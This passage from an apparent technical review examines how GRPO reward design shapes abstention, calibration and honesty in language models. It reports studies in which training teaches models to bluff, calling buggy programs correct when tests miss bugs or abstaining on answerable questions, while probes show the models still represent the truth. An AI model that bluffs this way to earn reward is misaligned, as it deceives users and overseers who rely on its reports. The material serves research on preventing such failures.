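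They make the change after normalization because of what happened when they put the bonus into the reward instead. It raised the group's mean on hard questions, which reduced the advantage of the rare right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

The adjustment strengthens the push towards or away from abstention but doesn't move the threshold, because the bonus changes sign at $\hat q = 1/2$. The benefit over TruthRL is also doubtful. Pan and colleagues' method beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 subsets of AbstentionBench, using a score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce at least 17 wins about 36% of the time. Each result comes from one run of 20 steps on 656 questions. A bonus of 0.3 times the usual size gave worse results than either no bonus or the full one, which suggests that runs vary a good deal.

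These runs are a second case in which a three-valued reward did not lead to runaway abstention. But they used $\lambda = 1$ and few training steps, so they provide little evidence about harsher penalties or longer training.

### Reading a group of abstentions

A group of eight abstentions is the right outcome for a question the model can't answer and a failure for one it can. The rewards are identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart from the training log. The developer can instead keep a fixed set of questions that the model answered reliably before training, and test the model on them every few hundred steps, both with and without the option to abstain. If accuracy stays high without the option but the model attempts fewer questions with it, the model is abstaining on questions it can answer.

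The log should also count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because the average reward can rise from better answers or from more abstentions. Filters should also distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. A filter that discards every group without a right answer, as *DAPO*'s does, would remove the groups containing both, from which the model learns to say "I don't know".

With a penalty of 1, TruthRL's results support using ordinary GRPO, provided the checker accepts right answers in different wordings. With a larger penalty, mean-centred advantages preserve the developer's chosen threshold but don't prevent a collapse. Including enough questions that the model can answer reduces that risk, since the collapse happens only if answering every question loses points. A developer who needs a high threshold and can't change the mix of questions has good reason to try the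 confidence report. Che and colleagues compared it with the error penalty on only two language models, but they also cite successes by Damani and colleagues (2025) with a similar reward that combined correctness with a Brier score.

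## Stated confidence and claims that cannot be checked

A model can also output its confidence in an answer or a forecast. This confidence is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward gives no incentive for calibration. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, it gives a confident error the same reward as a hesitant one. The usual remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose average is highest when the stated probability is the true one, such as the Brier score in the previous section. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make a proper scoring rule reward overconfidence.

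### Overconfident forecasts

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to forecast events that are partly random. The first experiment used 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes". The model was a simple table that chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells, with outcomes from a real laboratory screen. The reward in both experiments was the log score, a proper scoring rule equal to the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome.

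They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean of the other rewards in the group:

| Training | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, simulation | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
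| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. In the simulation, GRPO training led to forecasts of 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it.

Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. It was 75% for all four methods in the simulation and 67% or 68% on the gene task. The problem did appear in GRPO's average reward on held-out gene questions, which began to fall early in training.

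### Why the division favours 0.9 over 0.8

All the forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, half of the forecasts in a group are 0.8 and half are 0.9, and the score is minus the squared error:

| Outcome | Chance | Score of 0.8 | Score of 0.9 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 80% | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.9, by 0.03 |
| It doesn't happen | 20% | −0.64 | −0.81 | 0.8, by 0.17 |

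On average, the honest forecast of 0.8 scores higher by $0.2 \times 0.17 - 0.8 \times 0.03 = 0.01$. Mean-centred advantages preserve this difference. Dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 to the forecast that scores better on the actual outcome and −1 to the other, however large the gap between them. Training then favours the forecast of 0.9, because it scores better 80% of the time.

A forecast of 0.99 would beat one of 0.9 by the same margin, so the forecasts keep rising. Forecasts for an event with a 60% chance would also end up near 99%, but more slowly, which explains why the simulated forecasts split at 50%. As with length rewards, the push doesn't weaken as the forecasts converge.

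### When the distortion is not overconfidence

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Let $q_k$ be the probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores when that outcome occurs. In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation pulls the forecasts towards

$$\tilde q_k \;\propto\; \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

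instead of $q_k$. The two agree only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal.

When there are two outcomes and the forecasts are close to some value $f$, the spread of the scores is proportional to $1-f$ if the event happens and to $f$ if it doesn't. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the odds of the new target are therefore the true odds multiplied by the odds of $f$. For an event with an 80% chance and forecasts near 0.8, the new target has odds of $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1, or a probability of about 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the target has moved to about 98%.

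With three outcomes, the same division can make a model underconfident. Suppose the true chances are 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. Half of the group forecasts 40%, 30% and 30%, and the other half forecasts 30%, 35% and 35%. The first forecast is closer to the truth, and its average Brier score is better by 0.03. But it scores better only when the first outcome occurs, which is 45% of the time. With the division, the second forecast gains probability, so the model's estimate for the most likely outcome falls.

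In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the distortion was overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a dated news archive and forecast real events from the prediction market Polymarket. They ran the training with and without the division, using either the Brier score or the log score as the reward. The table gives the Brier error at step 39, which runs from 0 to 2, with lower values better:

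| Reward | With the division | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model's error was 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse in both runs. About half of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, which count as the worst possible forecast. The run with the division produced 121 of them in 3,188 forecasts, and the run without it produced 3. The second row is better evidence because its two runs had similar numbers of unusable answers, 10 and 13. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair of runs. The main version of the method omits the division, and it reduced the error to 0.626.

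Without the division, a confidence reward can teach a model something useful from uniform groups. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on the household tasks of ALFWorld. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that it would complete the task, and a Brier reward compared this with the outcome. If all six attempts at a task fail, the success reward gives no signal, but the Brier reward is still 0.96 for a confidence of 0.2 and 0.64 for a confidence of 0.6. The side reward is again the only signal in a group of failures, but here it teaches the agent that the task is hard for it.

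With mean-centred advantages, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not decline. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it had more difficulty telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Hathidara did not repeat the live training with the division, so the result shows only that mean-centring can work here.

### Paying for an unchecked claim

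A forecast can eventually be checked against its outcome, but some claims cannot be checked this way. A model can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which the program fails, but no finite set of tests can prove in general that a program is correct. When the reward is based on tests, a model can therefore earn it by bluffing that a buggy program is correct, as long as the tests miss the bug.

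*Honesty Is a Race* works out when training teaches a model to bluff. The reward pays $b$ for the unchecked claim, $r$ for a claim whose evidence passes a check, and nothing if the evidence fails. An attempt at the checked claim passes with probability $p$, so it earns $pr$ on average. In a group of $n$ answers with $k$ bluffs, the average mean-centred advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b).$$

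Every group that contains both kinds of answer favours the attempt if $pr/b > 1$ and the bluff if $pr/b < 1$. For example, with $b = 0.6$ and $p = 0.77$, these groups favour the attempt only if $r$ exceeds 0.78.

The study tested this condition on three tasks:

| Task | Cases that test honesty | Unchecked claim | Claim with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, a simple logic language | Goals that don't follow from the given facts and rules | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Underivable", with a list of everything that does follow |
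| Code | Python functions with a planted bug | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input that exposes the bug |
| Abstention | Grade-school mathematics problems | "I don't know" | A numerical answer |

The abstention task uses the error penalty $\lambda$ from the previous section. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. The condition then becomes $\lambda < p/(1-p)$, the same threshold as in that section. In this task, the dishonest claim is saying "I don't know" when the model does know.

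For the logic and code tasks, honesty is the share of test cases in which the model's most likely answer is the honest one. For abstention, it is the share of problems the model answers. The study counts a run as surviving if honesty ends at 60% or more and as collapsed if it ends at 20% or less. The last two columns show the nearest values of $pr/b$ at which all runs collapsed or all survived, with $p$ measured before training:

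| Model and task | $p$ | Collapsed at | Survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Datalog with two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Datalog with three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same after extra training | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
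| Qwen2.5-1.5B, abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse. Most entries rest on a single run, though, and the ranges for code are wide.

In the abstention task, the threshold was $\lambda = 2.34$. With $\lambda$ at about 0.6, the model declined 1% to 3% of the problems. At about 9.4, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Che and colleagues had found this kind of collapse in models that had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token. Here the model stated its decision in ordinary words on the final line, so the collapse doesn't depend on the first-token restriction.

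### A checker against random pay

Some runs survived slightly below the threshold because training raised $p$. To test this explanation, the study replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest claims at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for better evidence.

At $pr/b = 0.95$ on the easier logic task, honesty first fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while in all four lottery runs it ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, above the 0.81 needed for attempts to earn more reward on average than bluffs. Nearly all of this was real improvement, since the model's choice of easier questions explained only about one point of a 12-point rise measured on the training questions.

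The study's title refers to this race, in which attempts must become good enough before bluffs crowd them out. For the harder logic task at $pr/b = 0.92$, a prediction recorded in advance gave each run with the checker a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, although they ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended near zero.

### Unanimous groups on both sides

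If $h$ is the probability of the honest claim on a buggy program, a group pushes the model towards that claim by an average of

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(pr-b).$$

The factor $h(1-h)$ goes to zero as the answers become unanimous, as it does in the collapse into abstention. Once the model almost always bluffs, training has hardly any honest claims to reinforce, even if they would now earn more reward. On the logic task, runs well below the threshold ended with no honest answers.

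Correct programs complicate this, because "correct" is the right answer for them. Their groups teach the model to say "correct", and since both kinds of program share the same parameters, this also makes it say "correct" about buggy ones. To first order, honesty on buggy programs rises only if

$$\tilde p\,r - b \;>\; s\,c\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

Here $W_t$ and $W_o$ are the sums of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy and the correct programs, respectively, where $h$ is the probability of answering "buggy". The penalty for calling a correct program "buggy" is $c$, $s$ measures how strongly an update on correct programs affects buggy ones, and $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted by $h(1-h)$. On the code task $c$ equals $b$, and $sW_o/W_t$ started close to 1 for both models, so $pr/b$ had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

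As the model learns to recognize correct programs, the sampled answers about each one also become unanimous and affect training less, which in this case helps honesty. If $h$, the chance of wrongly calling a correct program buggy, falls from 20% to 1%, $h(1-h)$ shrinks to about a sixteenth of its earlier value.

This produces a dip in runs just above the threshold. At $pr/b = 1.25$, the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from recognizing 66% of buggy programs to 0% by step 30, then climbed back to 39% by step 100. The 0% was measured on the model's most likely answers, so random sampling must still have produced some honest attempts for training to reinforce. A developer who stopped the run at step 30 would have wrongly concluded that the reward had failed.

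Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip, but after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. Paying too much for the honest claim causes a milder version of this problem:

| Model | $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Before training | 66% | 80% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Before training | 65% | 74% |
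| | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% |

The study used measurements taken before training to predict a ceiling of about 2.2, above which the push from buggy programs would outweigh the pull of correct ones. The results fit this prediction, although each row comes from one run. A developer has to log the two kinds of program separately, as with harmful and harmless requests.

### Generous pay first, then a cut

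The race and the dip suggest training with a large reward for checked claims until $p$ has risen, then reducing it. By then the model makes better attempts, and the groups on the other class are nearly unanimous and have little effect on training.

On the harder logic task, the generous phase rewarded only valid evidence and raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. After the reward was cut, three runs stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps and ended between 78% and 82%. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering.

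On the easier task, the study cut $pr/b$ from 3 to 0.95, calculated with the initial $p$. Bluffs returned and reached about 8% of sampled answers, then became rare again because attempts now passed often enough that most mixed groups favoured honesty. The study suggests waiting to change the reward until the current success rate satisfies $pr/b > 1$ at the new reward.

The simplest solution is to stop rewarding unchecked claims where the task allows it. In the logic task, either answer can be backed by a proof, and the study rewarded one without proof only to imitate coding tasks. When it rewarded only valid evidence, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%.

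### Removing the division does not prevent bluffing

All of these runs used mean-centred advantages, so removing the division, which corrects the overconfident forecasts, doesn't prevent this failure. If bluffs earn a higher average reward than honest attempts, training reinforces bluffing even when the estimate of the average reward is accurate.

The division would move the threshold. Suppose $b = 0.6$, $r = 0.65$ and $p = 0.77$, so an attempt earns only 0.50 on average. In a group with one attempt and seven bluffs, the attempt's advantage is:

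| | Evidence passes (77%) | Evidence fails (23%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | +0.04 | −0.53 | −0.09 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −2.65 | +1.43 |

Mean-centring discourages the attempt, while GRPO encourages it because the attempt passes more often than it fails. By the study's calculation, the division would lower the threshold for its first logic model to $r = b$, or $pr/b = 0.77$.

By the same algebra, GRPO discourages honesty when checked claims usually fail. With $p = 0.4$ and $r = 3b$, an attempt earns 20% more than a bluff on average, but the only attempt in a group gets an average advantage of −0.53. Once honest attempts had become rare, training would make them rarer still. These shifts are predictions, because the study did not train any model with GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

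### The collapsed models still represent the truth

The study used a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test whether the collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of logic problem apart. The study fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged afterward.

In ten collapsed runs on the easier task, the probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models still represented the distinction internally, but their answers did not reflect it, which is why the study calls the behaviour bluffing. However, the probe's scores for underivable goals had shifted, and at its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, as the models themselves did. A developer using such a probe as an alarm would therefore need some cases with known answers to reset the cutoff during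 training.
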